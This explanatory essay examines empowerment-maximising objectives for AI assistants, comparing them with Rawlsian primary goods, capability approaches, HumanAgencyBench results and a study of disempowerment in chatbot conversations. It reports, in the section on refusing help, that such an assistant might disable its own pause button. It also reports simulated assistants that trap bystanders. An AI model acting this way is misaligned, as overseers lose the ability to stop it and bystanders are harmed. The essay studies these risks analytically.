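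Yang and colleagues then moved the goal and a key around to make 110 versions of one layout. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box into the hallway and block it. The harm also persisted when the two people had different goals, and Yang and colleagues attributed it to the shape of the space, not to a conflict between the two people's goals.

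All 110 versions shared one hand-made floor plan. The revision tested randomly generated layouts and found disempowerment in 27 to 96% of them, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who cite the revision, give a range of 27 to 56% for an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment, which suggests that the highest rates came from other objectives. The revision also included an assistant that knows the user's goal and tries to make the user more likely to reach it. The new title fits this wider scope, since the problem comes from serving one person in a shared space, and empowerment is one way of doing that.

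These rates are weak evidence about real homes. The program that generated the layouts put the user in a spot with few exits, placed boxes around them, and kept the bystander's route to their goal clear, so in every layout the user needed help and the bystander could be made worse off. Yang and colleagues also note that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. Real homes do have hallways, but a real bystander would object to being shut in one, which the simulated bystander could not do.

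### What it costs to include the bystander

The obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. It removed most of the harm, though Yang and colleagues had expected it to fail. The bystander gained empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts, and in the others the change was too small to distinguish from zero. (The share that gained is 52% in the main text but 48% by the counts in the appendix.) Where bystanders gained, they had only about 2% more empowerment than with an assistant that moved at random.

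Across the 106 layouts, this method gave the user a significantly lower reward than an assistant that served only the user, and gave the bystander a significantly higher one. In the layout shown in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. By contrast, the caregiving study had reported extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another. The later paper raises the question of whether a method that lowers the user's reward so much still counts as assistance, and the revision responds that accepting the loss might be closer to what society wants. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be difficult in a hospital corridor.

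Adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment together doesn't rule out harm either. If an action raises the user's empowerment by 3 bits and lowers the bystander's by 2, the sum rises by 1 and the assistant goes ahead.

### Adding up several people's power

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, and I is each person's individual power. The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. With ξ at 1, a person with no power adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 10 bits adds about 1/1,000. A smaller sum means a higher P.

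| First person | Second person | Total bits | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 | 0.68 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 11 | just under 1 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 | just under 0 |

As long as one person has only 1 bit, P stays below 1 no matter how powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because their main worry is that people will lose power. One of their axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged. According to a footnote in the 2025 version, the assistant can make up for taking one option from a person who has many by giving two to somebody with equally many, or five to somebody with twice as many.

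The same formula protects a person's last bit, meaning their last choice between two things. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the assistant takes one person's bit, that person adds 1 to the sum. The other still adds more than zero, however many bits they gain, so the sum exceeds 1 and P falls. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights, and acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

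The protection weakens as the number of people grows. The proof covers up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit each, which is one person when ξ is 1. With two others and the same ξ, the sum starts at 1.5, and the assistant can justify taking the third person's last bit if that raises the other two above 2 bits each. With a thousand others, it needs to give each of them only about 0.0015 extra bits. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The corollary is correct, but an assistant that served a city with ξ at 1 could take someone's last choice to make things slightly more convenient for everyone else.

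In a small household, P corrects some of the bias against people with ties. If the assistant can give one more bit to either the mother, who has 1 bit, or the man next door, who has 3, P rises to 1.42 if the mother gets it but only to 0.83 if the man does. P also counts the child. Suppose the child has 2 bits while the mother is at home and none when alone. If the assistant got the mother out of the house, she would go from 1 bit to 3, but P would fall from 0.42 to −0.17, so the assistant would leave the two together.

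But it would do so because of the child's options, not the bond between them. If a robot nanny could give the child the same 2 bits, sending the mother out every evening would raise P to 1.42. The loss of their evenings together would count against this only if those evenings were on somebody's list of goals, and each would count as one goal among many. Such an objective can therefore protect everyone in a family and still give the assistant a reason to replace what they do for one another.

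Heitzig and Potham also mention using the long-term version of P as a limit. The assistant would serve its user by some other method, perhaps goal inference, but would take only actions that keep total power from falling in the long run. This might be better for the user than joint empowerment, since the assistant wouldn't have to work on behalf of bystanders. But because the limit applies to the total, the assistant may still take power from a bystander if the user gains enough. If the user has 1 bit and the bystander has 3, an action that changes these to 3 and 2 raises P from 0.68 to 1.42. Nobody has yet reported testing P on a group of people.

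### What people can only do together

The first axiom behind P, which Heitzig and Potham call individualism, requires it to depend only on the power of separate individuals. Some kinds of power hardly show up when measured one person at a time. Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether a field becomes a park or a car park. The model includes no information about what they want, so it treats every other vote as a coin toss. One resident's vote decides the result about 2.5% of the time, so each gets the outcome they want 51.3% of the time. With ζ at 2, and leaving aside goals already attained, each resident has −0.93 bits of power, compared with −1 bit if a machine tossed a coin to decide.

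By this measure, if the vote is abolished, each resident loses 0.07 bits and P falls by the same amount. An assistant could more than offset this loss by giving every resident slightly more choice about something else. But the residents would no longer be able to get either outcome by agreeing on it. This example is an inference from the formula.

The town would lose what *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) calls collective self-governance, meaning a community's capacity to decide together how to run itself and the ongoing practice of doing so. In the paper's account, power may concentrate in a few hands, or everyone may lose it, for instance when a society hands its tax policy to an automated system. P guards against the first because it rewards an equal distribution of power. It is much less sensitive to the second, in which each person loses a share of influence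 that was already tiny.

To address this gap, Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote measuring the *collective power* of any group by how well its members could together attain collective goals, and then basing P on the power of every group as well as every person. The town would then have 1 bit while it could vote and −1 bit under the coin toss. But even a village of 30 people contains more than a billion groups. Somebody would have to choose which of them count and what each might want, just as somebody has to write the list of goals for one person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report a related gap in earlier work on helping several people at once, where every method they reviewed either measures one person at a time or leaves goals out.

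Heitzig and Potham also state that they did not study people's ability to affect other people's power. Suppose a man has 1 bit of power and his sister has 6, and an assistant could let him decide which of four cities she works in. If every state of the world counts as a possible goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, he gains about 2 bits and she loses about 2. Because he started with so little, P rises from 0.96 to 2.42, so the assistant lets him choose her city.

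## Can the objective be neutral between ways of life?

The assistant that lets a man choose his sister's city has no built-in preference about where she should live. Heitzig and Potham did not write their formula to favour brothers, and it contains nothing about cities, careers or families. The formula therefore has *neutrality of aim*, meaning that nobody designed it to favour one way of life over another. *Neutrality of effect* is a stronger condition, which an objective meets only if it favours no way of life in practice, whatever its designers intended.

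The usual measures of empowerment do not meet the stronger condition. People who move around, keep their savings or have nobody to look after tend to score higher than people who have settled down, spent their money or had children. Political philosophers have argued about the same gap between neutral aims and unequal effects since the 1970s, when critics found it in an influential theory of justice.

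### Goods for any plan of life

John Rawls published that theory in 1971. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that he wanted a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, which judges a society by how much satisfaction it produces. Utilitarians have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and people with different religions and ambitions are unlikely to agree on how to do that. Rawls instead compared people's shares of *primary goods*, which are rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. He assumed that rational people want more of these whatever else they want, because nearly every plan of life requires them.

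Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it, their talents or their idea of a good life. They can't pick principles that suit their religion, because they don't know whether they have one, but they know that primary goods will be useful. He argued that they would put equal basic liberties first and refuse to trade them for money. They would allow unequal incomes only where the inequality helped the people with the least.

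The parties in Rawls's original position don't know their own aims, and an assistant that maximises empowerment doesn't know what the person it helps wants, so it provides what is useful for almost any aim. Cannell's argument that long plans all begin with acquiring health, wealth and allies is close to Rawls's assumption that people want primary goods whatever else they want.

Two critics challenged the assumption in 1973. Adina Schwartz argued in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* that a preference for more primary goods would help produce a society based on wanting more wealth. Someone who took part in the thought experiment and then discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable, and she would still have to live in it if she turned down the extra money.

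Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualism. Primary goods such as income and liberties help a person a great deal in carrying out an individual plan, like writing novels or starting a business. They help much less if the person's idea of a good life depends on how everyone around them lives, as in a community that shares its work and worship.

The economist Anthony de Jasay raised a different doubt in *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a chapter available on Econlib. He questioned whether people always want more of what Rawls calls primary goods. He compares a plan of life to climbing a mountain, and primary goods to climbing boots. Boots are only useful as tools, and a climber who has a good pair doesn't need a second. Rawls himself, in arguing for his principles, supposed that people care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum, and de Jasay finds this hard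 to reconcile with always wanting more. The same doubt applies to empowerment, because each further option always adds something to the score, though less than the one before.

Rawls gave a partial answer in the original book: nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. Replying to his critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), he argued that people in a just society are free to form whatever communities they like. Some ways of life will lose members, but he questioned whether a way of life was viable if it could not survive among people who were free to leave it. In a later essay, *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, he treated the claim that his theory must be "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism" as a misunderstanding. He acknowledged that the theory relies on several ideas of the good, including primary goods, the political virtues and the good of a well-ordered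 society. He also defended only neutrality of aim, giving up neutrality of effect as impracticable because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to sustain.

Alan Patten, a more recent defender of liberal neutrality, proposed *neutrality of treatment*, which judges a government by whether it accommodates rival ways of life equally, rather than by its aims or effects. One religion may still grow while another shrinks, as long as the government did not accommodate the first more than the second. This test suits an assistant well because its designers can control what it helps people do, but not how those people's lives turn out.

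### The charge as an argument

The literature on empowerment does not contain a full version of Schwartz's and Nagel's charge. By analogy with theirs, it would run as follows.

1. An assistant that maximises empowerment helps a person only in ways that raise the person's score.
2. Help of that kind suits some ways of life better than others.
3. An objective that consistently suits some ways of life better than others is not neutral between them.
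4. So the objective is not neutral between ways of life.
5. Supporters recommend the objective because it is neutral.
6. So the supporters lose a reason for recommending it.

Step 1 is true of an assistant that only maximises the score. It is not true of the lunar-lander copilot, which also had a reward for landing, and it is only roughly true of Heitzig and Potham's assistant, which chooses high-scoring actions more often but not always.

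Step 2 depends on how much the person already has. Someone locked in a room, or unable to get into a swimming pool because of steps, will benefit from almost any help that raises their score, whatever they want to do with their life. The traveller and the villager differ only once both have the basics, when one wants more places to go and the other wants to be left to finish the hall roof. So the charge is weak against an assistant that helps people with few options, such as a caregiving robot, and much stronger against one that helps people who are already comfortable.

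The direction of the bias also depends on how the designer describes the state. When the description listed projects instead of towns, the villager scored higher than the traveller, and when it sorted the projects into four kinds, the two tied. A designer could choose the description that makes them tie, but would then have decided in advance that the two lives deserve the same score, so the neutrality would come from that decision and not from the formula.

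One part of the bias remains however the situation is described. When chance plays no role and delay carries no penalty, an irreversible step never raises a person's score, so someone who builds a life around a vow or gives away a fortune gains nothing by this measure.

Whether step 3 is true depends on what "neutral" means. If it means neutrality of aim, the step is false, because designers can favour a way of life without meaning to. If it means neutrality of effect, the step is true by definition, but Rawls can reply that no objective could be neutral in this sense. The charge is harder to answer if "neutral" means neutrality of treatment. An assistant has a reason to refill the savings of the sister who bought a boat but no reason to help her sail it. A designer could change this difference in what the assistant does for people.

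Step 5 is the weakest, because supporters usually claim less than neutrality between ways of life. They call the objective goal-agnostic, which is true of the original measure. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* aims to help people reach the states they desire, not all states. Heitzig and Potham come closer to claiming neutrality when they say that their measure covers "any possible conditions a human might happen to desire". So the argument succeeds against anyone who recommends empowerment on the grounds that it takes no side between ways of life. It does not affect the separate argument that an assistant that makes no estimate of a person's goal cannot act on a mistaken estimate.

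### Turning help down

Rawls's theory and an empowerment objective differ in ways that mostly make the problem worse for the assistant.

Primary goods are claims that citizens have on their society and may leave unused. If a monk gives his income to the poor, a Rawlsian state has still done its duty once he has received his fair share, however little he has left in the bank. An assistant that maximises his empowerment would behave more like a state that refilled his account every month.

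One could give the monk the right to refuse. Heitzig and Potham's assistant partly allows this, since it carries out confirmed orders, but it would then look for other ways to raise his score. He could pause it, but by their analysis it might disable the pause button. Only a rule outside the objective could guarantee his right to refuse.

The two also differ in why they ignore people's goals. Rawls keeps people from knowing their own goals so that they will choose principles fairly. Once they have chosen, they learn who they are and live accordingly. The assistant stays ignorant of a person's goals while helping them, even though the person may know exactly what they want and be able to say so. Heitzig and Potham's reasons are that people's goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour. These reasons concern the risk of error, so they are weaker when a person has stated the same goal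 for thirty years.

Another difference is that people in Rawls's thought experiment would not give up a basic liberty for a higher income. Individual power is measured in a single unit, the bit, and under Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, a gain in someone's ability to change the wallpaper can make up for a loss in their ability to practise a religion. The measure therefore gives no special protection to the liberties that Rawls thought people with different ideas of the good would all want to secure first.

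### Bias compared with the alternatives

Heitzig and Potham come closest to arguing that every objective has some bias and that empowerment's is milder. They point out that goal inference assumes a person has one true set of preferences that an observer could identify, and that an approach based on people's values would require the assistant to understand the world even more deeply.

The argument is most persuasive when mistakes would be hard to undo. If an assistant learned the values of one company or one generation and nobody could easily change it afterwards, people might have to live with those values for a very long time, a danger called *value lock-in*. An assistant that kept people's options open would at least leave them able to change course. It would also avoid one kind of *paternalism*, in which an assistant interferes with people for their supposed good, based on its own idea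 of a good life.

An assistant can't protect people's ability to make meaningful choices without some view of which choices are meaningful. Counting rooms, for example, means counting storerooms as choices that matter. Always rewarding more options could also lock in the value judgment that keeping options open is better than using them.

Assistants that maximize empowerment may make smaller errors for each person than assistants that infer goals, but their errors all go in the same direction. Suppose assistants that infer goals serve 1,000 people and misjudge 100 of them. Some of those 100 might get too many invitations and others too few. If 1,000 empowerment assistants each gave a slight push towards going out and saving money, the pushes would add up. Goal inference can have the same problem when every assistant relies on one model, as when writing suggestions made Indian writers' prose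 more Western. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

### Using options to give options up

A second reply is that people with more options can still commit to one of them, such as marrying, joining an order or buying the piano, so nobody loses by having more to choose from. Rawls relied on the same idea when he said that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. Cannell said that the woman who wanted to die after 500 years might by then be powerful enough to ignore the assistant.

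The reply works when someone gives a person options once and then leaves, but it works less well for an assistant that stays, because the commitment lowers the score the assistant is trying to raise. Some commitments are also valuable only because they remove options. Suppose two people could run a shop together or leave town. The shop needs both of them, and a model with no assumptions about their goals treats each as equally likely to stay or leave.

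| | Capability for the shop | Capability for leaving | Individual power of each (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 50% | 100% | 0.32 bits |
| Both bind themselves to stay | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

If delay doesn't matter, both lose power when they make the promise, and the total that Heitzig and Potham use for groups falls from −0.68 to −1. This happens for every permitted value of ζ, because before the promise each person has a certain option plus some chance of another, and afterwards each has only one certain option. An assistant that maximised the total would advise them against promising, even if both wanted the shop most. The result could reverse if the list of goals included living under such a promise as a goal in itself. No one has published this example, but it follows from the published formulas. So the reply shows that empowerment allows commitment, but an assistant that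 maximises it would still discourage people from committing themselves.

### Empowerment as one term or as a limit

Most people who work on empowerment do not want an assistant to maximise it alone. Du and colleagues added it to an ordinary reward with a small weight, and Cannell wants to use it only for the long term and to learn people's short-term values directly. Giving empowerment less weight reduces the bias proportionally, but the assistant then needs another way to learn what the person is trying to do.

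Heitzig and Potham suggest using long-term power as a limit, requiring either that it never fall over time or that it never fall below its starting level. They warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy.

Forbidding an assistant to lower its user's empowerment score could be worse for the user than having it maximise the score. The assistant could not help a woman spend her savings on a piano, because that would leave her with fewer options. The limit makes more sense for bystanders, who have not asked the assistant for anything. For the user, a fixed minimum well below the starting level would be more reasonable, because people could then give up most of their options but not all of them.

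### Setting the numbers in public

Another reply is to concede that the objective contains values and commit to stating them. Heitzig and Potham list the numbers in their formulas that express value judgements.

| Parameter | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|
| γ for people | Gives more weight to goals that take longer to attain |
| γ for the assistant | Gives more weight to people's power in the distant future |
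| ζ | Favours goals that people can attain reliably |
| ξ | Protects the people with least power more strongly |
| η | Favours a smoother path of power over time |
| ρ | Gives the assistant more reason to reduce uncertainty |

A seventh number sets how strictly the assistant maximises the result. Heitzig and Potham advise against full maximisation, because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, which a strict maximiser could damage.

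Publishing these numbers would be an advantage over a reward model that nobody can read, since a regulator or a user group could ask for a higher ξ and predict roughly what would change. But no value of γ or ζ stops the woman's score from falling when she buys the piano. With γ at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the purchase lowers her score by 0.21 bits instead of 3.8. The assistant would then have little reason to discourage the purchase, but it would also gain only 0.21 bits by giving savings to someone who had none. Under this formula, an assistant that is nearly neutral about spending must also be nearly indifferent to whether people have anything to spend.

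The list of goals and the state description matter at least as much as the numerical parameters, and they are harder to set in public. A citizen can argue about whether ξ should be 1 or 2, but it would take much longer to read a list of a million goals derived from a language model and notice that "be a good neighbour" appears once.

### A commitment instead of neutrality

Supporters could also stop relying on neutrality. Ronald Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books, distinguishes liberals who start from neutrality between ways of life, and believe in equality only as far as neutrality requires it, from liberals who start from equality and favour neutrality about personal morality as a consequence. He thinks starting from neutrality makes liberals more vulnerable to the charge that they avoid taking sides because they are sceptics about morality, who think no way of life is better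 than any other.

Heitzig and Potham's opening argument is closer to starting from a commitment. They say that a duty to empower others, especially those with little power, can be defended on grounds of good consequences, moral duty and virtue. On this view, an assistant should widen people's options because it matters that people can direct their own lives. The assistant's bias against vows and gifts is then a drawback, which could be worth accepting for people with few options but not for people with many.

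Heitzig and Potham end their paper by calling for a debate on whether AI agents should follow rewards or measures of human power. They compare it to the debate in economics between welfare theorists and supporters of the capability approach. Welfare theorists traditionally judge an arrangement by how far it satisfies people's preferences. Sen objected that people's preferences adapt to deprivation, so satisfying those preferences is a poor guide to how well people live. But supporters of the capability approach disagreed about whether to list the capabilities that matter. Sen declined to fix a list, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed one. Heitzig and Potham are closer to Sen on this point, because they would rather count every goal equally than choose the important ones.

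### A minimum for everyone and a plan for each

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, side with Nussbaum and build a formal account of what it means for an AI system to benefit someone. Their model starts from *functionings*, the things a person does or is, such as reading, being healthy or having friends. The functionings a person can achieve depend on their resources, their own characteristics and the society they live in. An older woman who wants to read needs books, the ability to see and read them, a library she can get to, and no social rule that keeps her out.

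A way of living is a combination of functionings. The set Q contains every way of living open to a person, and the smaller set Q* contains those that also meet certain minimums:

Q* = the ways of living b in Q for which r(b) is at least θ

Here r(b) rates how much of each basic capability a way of living gives the person, and θ is the minimum level of each. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's ten basic capabilities: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and thought, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. The minimums can vary with a person's disabilities, but not with their wealth or country.

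London and Heidari's first condition for an acceptable interaction is that it must not leave Q* empty, though Q* may shrink. An empowerment measure can therefore fall when the condition is met and rise when it is violated. Suppose a woman can live in any of 16 ways, 12 of which meet the minimums. Taking a job she loves would leave her with 3 ways, all above the minimums. Her empowerment would fall from 4 bits to 1.58, but the condition allows this because Q* is not empty. Another job would give her 32 ways of living, or 5 bits, but every one of them would ruin her health. An assistant that only counted options would recommend that job, although the condition forbids it.

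London and Heidari also hold that people have a claim to follow any reasonable plan of life that does not infringe the basic entitlements of others. An interaction that leaves someone above every minimum can therefore still be wrong if it restricts their chosen plan. They compare a writer who wants quiet hours at a computer with someone who works only to pay for camping and fishing. The two may have the same options but value them differently. London and Heidari rate a life separately on each of the person's goals, such as career and family, and do not add the ratings together. An assistant that followed them would have no set rate for trading evenings with a child against evenings at the cinema, whereas individual power gives equal weight to a goal of either kind that the person is certain to achieve.

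Their approach also lets people refuse. Someone who finds fulfilment in working long hours may be free to take time off and choose not to, and London and Heidari say that respect for that person's plan counts against forcing a holiday on them. Rawls gave his citizens the same freedom to decline.

The list is not neutral either. Suppose the monk asks an assistant to help him make his vow irrevocable, so that he can never own anything or leave again. If that put him below the minimum for control over his environment in every life still open to him, his Q* would be empty and the assistant would have to refuse, however long he had thought about it. This is an inference from the condition. London and Heidari discuss only the more general conflict between a social minimum and a plan that falls below it. But the list is biased against commitment only where a commitment would take someone below the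 minimum, while empowerment is biased against it at every level.

London and Heidari's approach requires detailed knowledge of the person. They distinguish a person's considered values from passing desires, and an assistant must tell these apart to protect a plan of life. They say they don't intend anyone to automate their criteria, because they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties. Heitzig and Potham set the approach aside for related reasons, since it requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people as well as the list of capabilities. London and Heidari therefore offer a standard for judging assistants, while an assistant could in principle calculate what Heitzig and Potham propose.

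### Six ways to support a user's agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, went further by turning stated values into a test. They define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action, and they chose six behaviours through which a chatbot might support it. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and an automatic process selected 500 of them. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then marked each chatbot reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The table shows the average scores of 20 leading models, which newer ones have since replaced.

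| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking when the request lacks crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Helping the user act on an unusual value | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement without being asked | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
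| Encourage Learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or adviser | 37.2% |

Avoid Value Manipulation is close to a direct test of neutrality. The imaginary user cares about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and has to give up a conventional benefit, such as money, to get it. An assistant scores well if it accepts the value and helps. An assistant that maximised empowerment would probably score badly. If a user preferred a salary of 50,005 to one of 60,000 because 50,005 is a palindrome, the assistant would have a reason to argue for the larger salary, which would buy more options. Anthropic's models had the best scores overall but the worst on this dimension, at 23.3%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. A company's general concern for its users' agency may therefore come with a tendency to correct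 their values.

Other dimensions favour the way of life of an independent person who decides alone and looks to other people for company. In the tests of important decisions, users ask the model to decide for them and give reasons, such as stress, but the model loses points if it does. In the tests of social boundaries, a chatbot scores higher if it refuses a user who wants it as a companion. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that one could reasonably see agreeing as better for the user's agency. They also say that the six dimensions embed assumptions that each need further study.

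People disagree about these assumptions. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average person agreed with the average of the other markers at only 0.32, and o3 agreed with the human average at 0.58. Agreement between o3 and the human markers was lowest for Encourage Learning (0.29) and highest for Defer Important Decisions (0.72). Still, critics can see from the published list which assumption to dispute, while critics of empowerment first have to work out the assumption from a formula.

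### Acting on one's own values

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, defines empowerment in a way that doesn't depend on the number of options a person has. It calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By this definition, a prisoner with almost no options can be empowered within that situation, and a millionaire can be disempowered. Buying the piano or staying at home with a child doesn't disempower the two women if those choices fit their values.

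Researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user were more common, at about one in 300. Problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's messages word for word, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, but the researchers could not tell why.

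These figures measure only potential harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what a person values or does afterwards. They come from one company's product, so they don't show how other chatbots behave. They suggest that most conversations are free of severe problems of this kind.

The study and HumanAgencyBench treat deference differently. Suppose an exhausted user asks a chatbot to choose between two job offers and promises to follow its choice. HumanAgencyBench deducts points if the chatbot chooses. The study does not count deference as disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose to follow an authority. Its assessment would depend on whether the choice fitted the user's values. The study also does not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. For example, someone who relies on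 satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

This account is fairer to settled and committed lives than any count of options, but it gives an assistant less reason to improve anyone's circumstances. The researchers say that a person can be empowered in their sense while the world around them still doesn't match their values. The neighbour who gave up swimming sees the steps accurately, values swimming and acts sensibly by staying at home, so the neighbour isn't disempowered under this definition, and an assistant that used only the definition would have no reason to restore the ramp. The assistant would also have to infer which of a person's values were authentic from what they said and did, which is much the same problem as inferring their goals.
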